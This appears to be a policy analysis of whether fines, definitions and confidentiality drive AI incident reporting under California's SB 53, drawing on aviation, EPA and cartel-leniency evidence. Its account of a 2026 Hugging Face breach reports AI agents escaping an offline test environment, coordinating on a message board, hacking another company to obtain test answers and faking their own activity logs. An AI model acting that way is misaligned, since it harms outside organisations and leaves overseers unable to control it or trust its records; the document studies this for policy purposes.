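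California's July draft penalised concealment more heavily relative to missed checks. Ten accidental missed checks that created no serious danger would have cost at most $100,000 in total, and knowingly hiding a dangerous incident would have cost up to $1 million. Reporting would have been cheaper whenever the chance of detection was above about 9 per cent. Under the flat maximum that replaced it, the threshold is 91 per cent if every violation is fined equally. If the missed checks had themselves created a serious danger, the July draft would have allowed $100,000 for each, and reporting would have been cheaper above 50 per cent. The draft's weakness was that it also set lower fines for a company that avoided learning about its own breaches. A judge could now restore some of the difference by treating concealment as much more severe than a missed check, but the acts do not indicate that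 a company should expect this.

Some supporters would object that small fines for the breaches lead to more breaches, and this is a real drawback. But they need not defend a large B, because they can raise C instead, and a company that reports never pays C. The chance of detection limits this approach. If B is $3 million and the chance is 2 per cent, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $147 million, and no court could impose that under the acts without counting days or something similar. If whistleblowers and auditors raised the chance to 25 per cent, a fine of just over $9 million would be enough.

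## The view that fines matter less than definitions, confidentiality and reputation

California can fine a developer for concealing an incident only if the law required the developer to report it. In 2026 AI systems from several companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and state officials concluded that the best-known case was not reportable. People who hold a third position on fines cite this gap in the law and argue that what a developer discloses depends mainly on how the law defines an incident, who will see the report, and how customers, courts and rivals will react.

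Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a large part of this argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They recommend a wider definition, stronger investigative powers, clear confidentiality rules and the option of anonymised reports. None of their recommendations concerns the size of fines.

The calculation of what a company saves by reporting supports them when an event falls outside the definition. Hiding the event then breaks no duty, so the company risks fines only for its underlying violations. Suppose there are m of these at f each, the detection probability is p, and the company gets no reduction for coming forward. By disclosing, it saves

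p·S − R − (1 − p)·m·f

where S is the other costs of being found out and R is the other costs of disclosing. The fine only ever reduces the saving, so a larger fine can never encourage a voluntary disclosure.

Suppose a company has three underlying violations at $1 million each, a 10 per cent chance of detection, and $2 million in legal costs if it discloses. If exposure would cost it $100 million in lost business, disclosing saves it $5.3 million on average. If exposure would cost only $40 million, silence is cheaper by $700,000 on average. In both cases the fines add $2.7 million to the expected cost of disclosing relative to staying silent, so the company's decision depends mostly on how much business it would lose through exposure. When detection is certain, the company pays the fines either way, so they don't affect its decision.

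### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in OpenAI's public products, and some used an unreleased model more powerful than any OpenAI sold.

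The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By then about a week had passed since the breach.

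OpenAI went on to publish much more than the short description SB 53 requires in a report. It added details in late July, when Hugging Face released a 23-page account. Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI at the time from security researchers, executives and the rest of the AI industry. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI staff described the message board. On August 26 the company published a technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to write.

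But OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could examine. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them. They could look only at events from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Fortune (2026) gave a shorter period, beginning on July 7.

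The excluded questions are the ones an attorney general would ask when looking for underlying violations, such as whether staff had monitored the agents as the company had promised. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the limits, including speed. Still, the limits resemble how lawyers handled the cyberattacks that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, in which companies acknowledged a breach but avoided a written account of its causes.

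### Why California said the attack was not reportable

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the attack had injured nobody. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

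Arnold and Llerena had gone through these conditions in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might equally have just been using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not planned for a real attack on another company.

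The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. The attack did limited financial damage, far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the three states' laws covered the event.

The evidence of deception became stronger 16 days after Snow spoke, when METR published an analysis finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could now argue that hundreds of agents cooperating to escape control and falsify records demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, even though this attack did little damage. The Office of Emergency Services did not adopt that reading. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

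Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, has been less certain than the agency. On December 7 she introduced AB 1, which would widen the definition to include the summer's incidents. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether the attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. A court could disagree with the agency, but a developer that had relied on the agency's view would have a strong defence against a fine.

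Governor Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the review that the California State Assembly described while the bill was pending concerns which companies the law covers, not how it defines an incident, so changing the definition would take a new law.

The maximum fine for not reporting incidents depends on how many of them meet the definition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of these events met the definition, the maximum fine for not reporting them is zero, even if legislators raised the maximum to $10 million per violation. If all of them had met the definition and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum would be more than $80 million at $1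 million per violation.

A wider definition would therefore affect reporting partly through the fines. Once the law required companies to report such events, the size of the fine for not reporting them would matter again, and so would the fines for any violations a report revealed.

### Disclosures that no law required

After OpenAI came forward, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents in which their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. OpenAI also announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until security was stronger (Fortune, 2026).

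The same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Concern about rivals might explain part of this, since a company that has already disclosed its worst incident loses little by supporting a law that would make its competitors disclose theirs.

These disclosures are the best evidence for the third position, since fines for silence can't explain them. But they show little about how companies treat incidents that nobody outside knows about. Hugging Face had found the attack, announced it and told OpenAI about it. The public was probably close to certain to connect the attack with OpenAI eventually, so the company only had to decide whether to explain the event itself or let others do so. This case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed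 the attack.

The less visible incidents suggest a different answer. In May, agents took over a German website, an incident that Reuters linked to OpenAI and that the company had not disclosed. The state alleges, but has yet to prove in court, that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation. Many of those events may have been minor, and a company has little reason to publish every failed test, but the public learned the number from a lawsuit.

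The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta would be better evidence of candour if no outsider had noticed the incidents. The companies also made them when regulators, journalists and rivals were looking for similar cases, so they had more reason than usual to expect discovery.

Disclosure also had legal consequences. On August 3, a group of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama then sent the company a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies volunteering information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

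It is hard to tell how much of this scrutiny resulted from OpenAI's disclosure, because the attack was already public. Staying quiet about incidents does not reliably keep a company out of court either. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups sued Google and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the three companies that Mission Local listed as having publicised incidents. The groups want a court order rather than money.

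### The first year of enforcement

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53's penalty clause. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that he was building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, but the investigation he discussed then concerned sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot.

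That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached this risk level, without those safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

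That dispute was about a definition too, but one the company had written itself. A company can also promise less, and KQED noted a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many leading AI companies were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

Bonta's lawsuit in November is much larger. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its precautions. Under SB 53, breaking a published framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk can each lead to a fine. But the lawsuit's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and on public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows the state to sue over conduct that breaks other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of such a case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson,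 2026) also highlighted the allegation that OpenAI had obstructed the state's investigation.

The possible penalty depends heavily on which law applies. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. But courts have also counted violations for misleading statements by the number of people who received them or the number of communications, as in the Johnson & Johnson case. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million.

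Supporters of the third position are therefore right that SB 53's fines are probably not the main legal risk for a developer with an embarrassing incident. But the larger risk also comes from penalties that grow with each violation and have no overall cap. A company that discloses an incident SB 53 doesn't cover could still help the state build a case under the older law.

### What the first annual report can show

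From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers at frontier developers. These will be the first official figures on how the law is working.

The incident figures will probably be low, and could well be zero, given how the agency read the definition in August. The reports are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether any developer has filed one, perhaps as a precaution. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

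A total of zero could mean that no reportable incident occurred, that companies interpreted the definition narrowly, or that they hid incidents. The whistleblower figures may help a little. If employees raised many concerns while developers reported no incidents, officials would have reason to ask whether companies were classifying events too narrowly. But the two sets of figures measure different things, since an employee can report a danger that is not a critical safety incident.

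### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation is the standard example of people reporting their own mistakes because they trust the organisation that receives the reports. In December 1974 an airliner struck a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

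The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes phone the sender for more details, and remove names and other identifying information before adding a selection to a public database. They return the part of the form that carries the sender's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. The FAA's rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone.

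The FAA may still learn of the violation in another way, such as from radar records. In that case it can put the violation on the person's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit or unqualified for the job;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
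- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Crimes and accidents fall outside the scheme entirely. NASA passes these reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

The scheme supports the third position less than it first appears to. A pilot who files a report gives the FAA no evidence and gains protection from suspension. Without the threat of suspension, that protection would be worthless. The penalty therefore encourages reporting, because the FAA waives it only for pilots who report. A larger penalty would make the protection more valuable.

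NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but the number can't show how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, some are more likely to than others, and NASA does not verify every account. A rise in reports about a runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. NASA can conclude only that a problem happened at least as often as people reported it. The total also can't show how many people would have reported without the immunity, because the FAA has offered some form of it from the beginning.

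As in the aviation scheme, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53 is not the one that sues. But the Office of Emergency Services can send a report to the attorney general with the company's name on it, and the law promises no immunity. NASA mainly collects reports of near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together, whereas SB 53 usually does not require a company to report the nearest equivalent, an AI agent that escapes and injures nobody.

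A frontier developer also resembles an airline more than a pilot. Airlines have a separate scheme, under which the FAA can forgo a fine if the airline discloses an accidental violation before the agency finds it, and the airline then fixes the cause. Immunity for individuals would still be useful in AI, because engineers who skipped a check may fear for their jobs.

Aviation combines this voluntary reporting with a legal duty to notify the government of accidents. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommended a similar mix for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from people who use the models. SB 53 follows that advice by letting members of the public report incidents too.

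In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Ziosi (2026) traces the law's general approach to the same group. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the companies' claims. The study also found that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

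Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models. If an anonymised report had described hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models, people in the industry would quickly have guessed that the developer was OpenAI. A confidential scheme for developers would therefore have to restrict what officials could do with a report, not just remove the company's name.

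## Environmental enforcement: whether polluters report when fines run by the day

Since the 1970s, American pollution laws have allowed fines for each day a violation continues. At the Clean Water Act's 2025 rate, a factory that broke one discharge limit every day for a year could face a penalty of almost $25 million, and Congress set no cap on the total a court can impose. If mounting penalties discourage reporting, companies under these laws should be reluctant to admit violations, and researchers can look for that reluctance in years of records.

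Companies report their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in two ways. Factories and sewage works that discharge into rivers must file regular reports on what they release. A company that finds a violation nobody else knows about can also disclose it voluntarily under EPA's Audit Policy and avoid most of the fine. Researchers who studied these systems examined how companies respond to inspections and to an offer of lower fines, but none compared companies facing capped fines with those facing uncapped fines.

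### Discharge reports that prove a company's own violations

Stafford (2005, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*) distinguished reports that the law requires from violations that companies disclose voluntarily. Under the Clean Water Act, permit holders must measure their discharges and send the results to EPA or the state, whether or not they exceeded their limits. A company can still choose not to file, or to file inaccurate results.

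An accurate report can prove that a company violated its permit. The $1.29 million penalty against the Virginia meatpacker Gwaltney, in the case about monthly averages, was based on its own discharge reports. Failing to report also violates the permit, so the penalty for that can grow by the day too.

Because a report is due every period, officials can see at once when one is missing and can send someone to take samples. A company therefore gains little by not filing. To hide a violation, it has to file a false report, which is a crime if done knowingly. Prosecutors have convicted plant operators of faking results, but we can't tell from convictions how common faking is, because they leave out anyone who wasn't caught. Sampling is a good way for an inspector to check that day's discharge, but it reveals little about the previous month's.

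This system supports the view that penalties make reporting worthwhile, provided that officials can tell when a report is missing. Under the state AI acts, they can't. A developer reports a critical safety incident only when one happens, so an attorney general who receives no report can't tell whether there was no incident or a developer concealed one. California's large developers already send the state a summary of internal-use risk about every three months. If they had to declare in each summary that no reportable incident had occurred, a company that hid an incident for a year would make about four false statements as well as missing one deadline.

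### What EPA forgives when a company comes forward

EPA adopted the Audit Policy in December 1995, after several companies discovered that practices they thought harmless were causing illegal emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) recount in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that these companies told regulators about problems officials might never have found, and called for protection after receiving significant fines for them. By 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential, gave immunity for violations they disclosed, or did both. EPA considered many of these laws too generous and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

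A federal environmental penalty usually has two parts. The "economic benefit" is the money the company saved or gained by breaking the law. The "gravity" part, as EPA (2000) defined it, is everything above that, and is the punishment. Under the Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole gravity part if a company meets nine conditions:

- it found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system;
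- it did not find it through monitoring that the law already required;
- it told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery;
- it did so before EPA, another regulator or a third party would probably have exposed the violation;
- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- the same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five;
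- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach a court order or an agreement with the agency;
- it cooperated with EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the one about audits gets a 75 per cent reduction instead. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify and not to routinely request audit reports.

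EPA never promises to waive the economic benefit, which is the money a company saved by not complying, even when the company reports itself. Stafford gives the example of a company that skipped its required daily sampling and can't go back to do it. The company still owes what it saved, so it can't profit by deliberately skipping the sampling and then confessing. This partly answers the objection to forgiving companies that report. Under the same rule, a developer that saved $600,000 by skipping a safety check would at least have to pay that back.

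The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by keeping the question with its engineers. A Californian AI developer might try to do this by arguing that it had not yet "discovered" an incident.

EPA has rarely used the exclusion for serious harm, which would otherwise look like a major obstacle for AI because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. According to agency figures reported by EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused the reduction on grounds of harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. In one of those cases a release had forced a neighbourhood to evacuate, and in another an employee had died.

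The Audit Policy is only guidance for EPA's own staff, and critics complained from the start that companies could not enforce it. Thousands of companies have used it anyway. A national EPA team recommends how to apply it consistently (EPA, 2021). An attorney general could probably publish a similar policy for AI developers without new legislation, although developers would have less reason to trust it until it had a track record.

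The policy remains in force, and EPA's enforcement has otherwise become more lenient. In August 2025 the law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* that in the vast majority of disclosures EPA seeks to recover only the economic benefit of noncompliance, and may waive that too if it is insignificant. In December 2025 Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, instructed staff to put quick compliance ahead of long negotiations and aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*).

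Lawyers disagreed about what this "compliance first" approach would change. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* urged companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while the approach lasted. Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* called the wording vague and pointed out that Pritzlaff had neither made audits confidential nor changed EPA's penalty policies. The National Law Review reported objections from some people in industry that companies with weak compliance programmes would benefit most. That complaint follows because a company gains less by volunteering violations if EPA treats the ones it finds itself more gently. The Audit Policy's discount then becomes less valuable even though its terms stay the same.

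### Companies mostly disclosed paperwork violations

EPA has cited the number of disclosures as proof that its Audit Policy works. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. To find out what was being disclosed, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases from the same years.

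| | Volunteered under the Audit Policy | Found through ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Emissions and other violations | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in EPA's own proceedings, $527,236 in court |

The largest disclosures came from telephone companies. GTE admitted 600 violations at 314 sites, and 511 of those violations were failures to report batteries containing sulphuric acid to the authorities. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected that EPA had counted each unreported battery separately. Ten other telecommunications companies then disclosed 1,300 violations at more than 400 sites, most of them also reporting failures.

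GTE's gravity penalty would have been $2.38 million, and its economic benefit was $52,264. It avoided 98 per cent of the total by coming forward. This case supports the critics of mounting penalties, because a company with hundreds of countable violations reported them under a policy that cancelled almost all of the fine. But the violations were minor, and the researchers could not observe what GTE would have done without the offer.

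Pfaff and Sanchirico showed why such an offer would mainly attract paperwork violations. Suppose the total fine is F, the gravity part is a share x of it, and EPA has a probability p of finding the violation on its own. A company that discloses pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent pays pF on average. Disclosing is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p. F cancels out, as in the basic calculation with no other costs.

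Paperwork violations save a company little money, so nearly all of the fine is the gravity component. A company that does not install pollution equipment may save a great deal, and it must pay back that economic benefit even if it reports itself. In the eight Audit Policy cases for which Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the split, the economic benefit was about 2 per cent of the total or less in six, about a third in another and about two-thirds in the last. The table gives the chance of detection above which disclosing is cheaper in each situation, including when the company found the violation without an audit and gets a smaller discount.

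| Economic benefit as a share of the fine | Found through an audit (100% off gravity) | Found another way (75% off gravity) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 27% |
| One-third | 33% | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 67% | 75% |

An AI developer's missed log reviews would probably be like GTE's battery violations, because they save only some staff time. Skipping a long safety test to release a model before a rival's could be worth far more than any fine under the state acts. A credit modelled on EPA's would therefore be least effective for violations like this, which the public would most want to hear about.

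Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation and offered others. Companies might report minor violations to distract officials from serious ones. Finding an emissions violation may cost more than finding a missing form. A company that admits illegal emissions may face a private lawsuit, since many environmental statutes let citizens sue polluters, but citizens generally cannot sue over a paperwork failure that has been corrected. This last explanation supports the view that a company's other liabilities matter more than the regulator's fine.

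The policy's conditions may also account for part of the pattern. A violation that a company finds through legally required monitoring does not qualify for the discount, which excludes most of the violations in Clean Water Act discharge reports. Unpermitted discharges into water made up 11 per cent of the violations in EPA's own proceedings and almost none of those that companies disclosed voluntarily. Some of the emissions violations that companies did not volunteer were therefore ineligible, or had already reached EPA in a compulsory report. The study is good evidence that the discount led companies to disclose mostly minor violations, but weaker evidence that they were hiding major ones.

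### Inspections appear to matter more than the size of the fine

Regulators inspect some facilities far more often than others. Eric Helland's 1998 study of the pulp and paper industry under the Clean Water Act estimated violations as well as inspections. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) summarises its result as showing that regulators generally behaved as if they had sorted mills into a trusted group and a targeted one. A mill caught in a violation joins the targeted group and can expect more inspections.

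Stafford asked whether disclosing a violation could get a facility out of that group. Among about 631,000 sites that handle hazardous waste, she identified the 325 that had voluntarily disclosed a violation in 2001, then checked which sites were inspected in 2002. Facilities that expect an inspection may be more likely to disclose, which would distort a simple comparison. To correct for this, she used state immunity laws, which should affect a company's decision to disclose but not an inspector's decision to visit.

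On average, a disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the following year by about four-fifths. The estimated chance fell from 15.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent for a typical facility with a violation on its record, and from 1.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent for one with a clean record. With only 325 disclosers, the exact size of these drops is uncertain, but the reward was clearly larger for facilities that officials already distrusted.

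Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations, and those not inspected in five years were less likely to. This supports the advocates of strong enforcement, but the companies were responding to the chance of detection, since all of them faced similar maximum fines. A company could also exploit the system by confessing to a trivial violation, then committing a serious one during what Stafford calls an "enforcement holiday", when regulators were not watching.

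Very few sites disclosed violations. Inspectors visited about 3 per cent of sites in 2001 and found violations at roughly a third of those. They choose riskier sites, so the rate elsewhere must have been lower. But if only one uninspected site in thirty had a violation, about 20,000 sites would have had one, while only 325 sites disclosed one. Many owners would not have known about their violations, and some violations would not have qualified for a reduction. Even so, a discount of up to 100 per cent on the punitive fine did not persuade most violators to come forward when the chance of an inspection was so low.

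State laws provide a separate test of whether fines or confidentiality matter more. Stafford found that immunity from penalties for the underlying violation roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, from about 0.02 per cent. Laws that only kept audit documents confidential had no measurable effect on disclosure. This favours the critics of mounting penalties over those who think confidentiality matters more than fines. The evidence is weaker for big companies. Among the 35,000 or so largest producers of hazardous waste, the estimated effect of immunity was smaller and could have been due to chance.

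Researchers disagree about whether enforcement leads companies to disclose violations. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had violated a law but not used the policy. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. Larger companies were more likely to disclose, and they mostly disclosed violations of reporting requirements, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had found.

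That comparison has a weakness, because companies entered the second group when officials caught them, usually through the inspections and enforcement whose effect was in question. Companies that officials ignored and that never confessed were missing. Stafford's data included them, which makes her result more convincing on this point. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel also found, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed.

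Short and Toffel later found that surveillance by regulators did more than threats did to make companies keep their promises to police themselves, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The article also quotes another scholar, James Salzman, as saying there was plenty of evidence that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

### Whether forgiveness made companies careless

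Stafford's 2005 model supports the objection that a discount can make companies less careful. A discount only lowers the expected cost of a violation, so it can't increase initial compliance unless regulators also change inspections or raise other fines.

To test this, she followed about 9,500 large hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001, before and after the policy began. Officials can record a violation only at a facility they inspect, so she estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. For a typical facility, the estimated chance of a violation fell from 21 per cent to 18 per cent after EPA introduced the policy. But the overall effect was not statistically significant. She found a clear change in only two EPA regions, and violations rose in one and fell in the other.

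The policy therefore did not clearly improve compliance, but the feared loss of care did not appear either, which weakens the case that supporters of large penalties make against disclosure credits. The result applies to a credit that still makes polluters pay the part of the penalty based on their economic benefit, which is less generous than full immunity.

Laws that kept audits confidential were associated with a fall of three percentage points in the chance of a violation, a different effect from the one Stafford later found for disclosure. Stafford suggested that confidentiality encourages companies to audit, and that audits let them fix problems before they become violations. Together with her 2007 results, this suggests that confidentiality helps persuade a company to look for its own failures, while lower fines help persuade it to tell the regulator. The critics' warning that a company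 might monitor less concerns the decision to look, so a legislator who shared their concern would need to address both that decision and the decision to report.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had moved inspections and other enforcement away from these companies, and the results suggested that this was justified.

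In a 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities under the Clean Air Act that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. The improvement appeared only among facilities with clean records. Regulators also did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of facilities with a history of violations, which conflicts with Stafford's finding that distrusted sites gained the most. The published summary reports the improvement without separating the two groups. In both versions, companies chose whether to disclose, so those that came forward may already have been improving their plants.

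### What polluters pay compared with the maximum

Pfaff and Sanchirico used EPA case records from 1994 to 1999 to calculate the average fine per violation under the Clean Water Act. The fines fell below what daily counting could have produced under the Act's maximum, which was then about $25,000 a day.

| Clean Water Act violations, 1994–99 | Number with a recorded fine | Average fine per violation |
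|---|---|---|
| Volunteered under the Audit Policy, before any reduction | 118 | $1,320 |
| EPA's own proceedings | 2,085 | $12,912 |
| Court cases | 134 | $607,993 |
| Court cases without four outliers | 130 | $260,547 |

The average fine in EPA's own proceedings was about half the maximum a court could impose for one day of violation, partly because Congress capped the fines EPA can impose under this act without going to court. The average court fine, leaving out the four outliers, equalled the maximum for about ten days of violation. The records don't include how long each violation lasted, so nobody can calculate the exact share of the maximum that courts imposed. In the Allegheny Ludlum case, where the number of days is known, the fine was less than a third of the maximum.

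The four outliers averaged about $11.9 million each and accounted for 58 per cent of all the money in the court cases. A company's lawyers could tell it that courts usually impose modest penalties, but that a few very large ones make up most of the total. A frontier developer would also find its penalty hard to predict, and it would have no earlier cases from which to judge how likely a very large one was.

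These averages give more support to critics who doubt that a huge theoretical maximum has much effect on managers than to critics who fear ruinous totals, because companies facing the most familiar uncapped penalties in American law have usually paid amounts a large business can absorb.

### What carries over to AI developers

An environmental inspector can take a sample from a pipe and compare it with the limit in a permit, so a company that falsifies its reports can be caught by someone who has never seen its records. An official who wants to know whether an AI model deceived its developer needs the developer's logs, and in the Hugging Face attack the agents had falsified some of those logs. The chance of detecting an AI incident depends much more on employees and on other companies that suffer harm. The studies of inspections suggest that this is a serious disadvantage, since facilities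 that officials ignored were the least likely to report their own violations.

Pollution violations are also frequent and mostly well defined, and companies can learn from thousands of earlier cases how EPA treats those that come forward. By contrast, the few frontier AI developers may report only a handful of incidents, under a definition that state officials and legislators already interpret differently. Developers cannot reliably estimate how an attorney general will respond until there have been a few cases, and a severe response to the first honest report could discourage other developers from reporting for years.

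EPA's most effective reward for companies that reported their own violations was far fewer inspections. States would find this hard to copy because none routinely inspects AI developers. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, will be the nearest equivalent, but legislators would be unwise to excuse a company from an audit because it had just reported a dangerous incident.

Legislators would also need to change some of EPA's conditions. One of them excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, and keeping it could exclude many of the failures a developer is likely to find. The state acts require a developer to follow its published framework, so a weekly log review promised in that framework is arguably legally required monitoring. A company that promised thorough monitoring would then get no reduction in its fine for violations the monitoring uncovered, while one that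 promised very little and happened to check its logs could have the punitive part of its fine cut by 75 per cent.

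## Cartel leniency: whether other liability undoes an offer of immunity

Confessing to a cartel, a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices or share out customers, usually doesn't settle the matter for a company the way disclosing a paperwork violation to EPA usually does. Antitrust authorities offer immunity from the fine, but the cartel's customers can still sue the company for what they overpaid, and that sum grows for as long as the cartel lasts.

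The German airline Lufthansa received full immunity for exposing an air cargo cartel. The railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued for €1.76 billion, more than twice the €776 million that the European Commission had fined the cartel's members (Bodnar, Fremerey et al., 2021, *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*). An AI developer could be in a similar position if a state forgave its fine under a frontier AI act while other lawsuits went ahead.

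### How immunity starts a race

In the United States, only the first cartel member to report receives immunity. In the European Union, the first pays no fine, and later ones can have their fines cut by up to half. Each member therefore has to worry that another will report first. *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), a US Justice Department paper, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would do best if both stayed silent, but each can go free by betraying the other.

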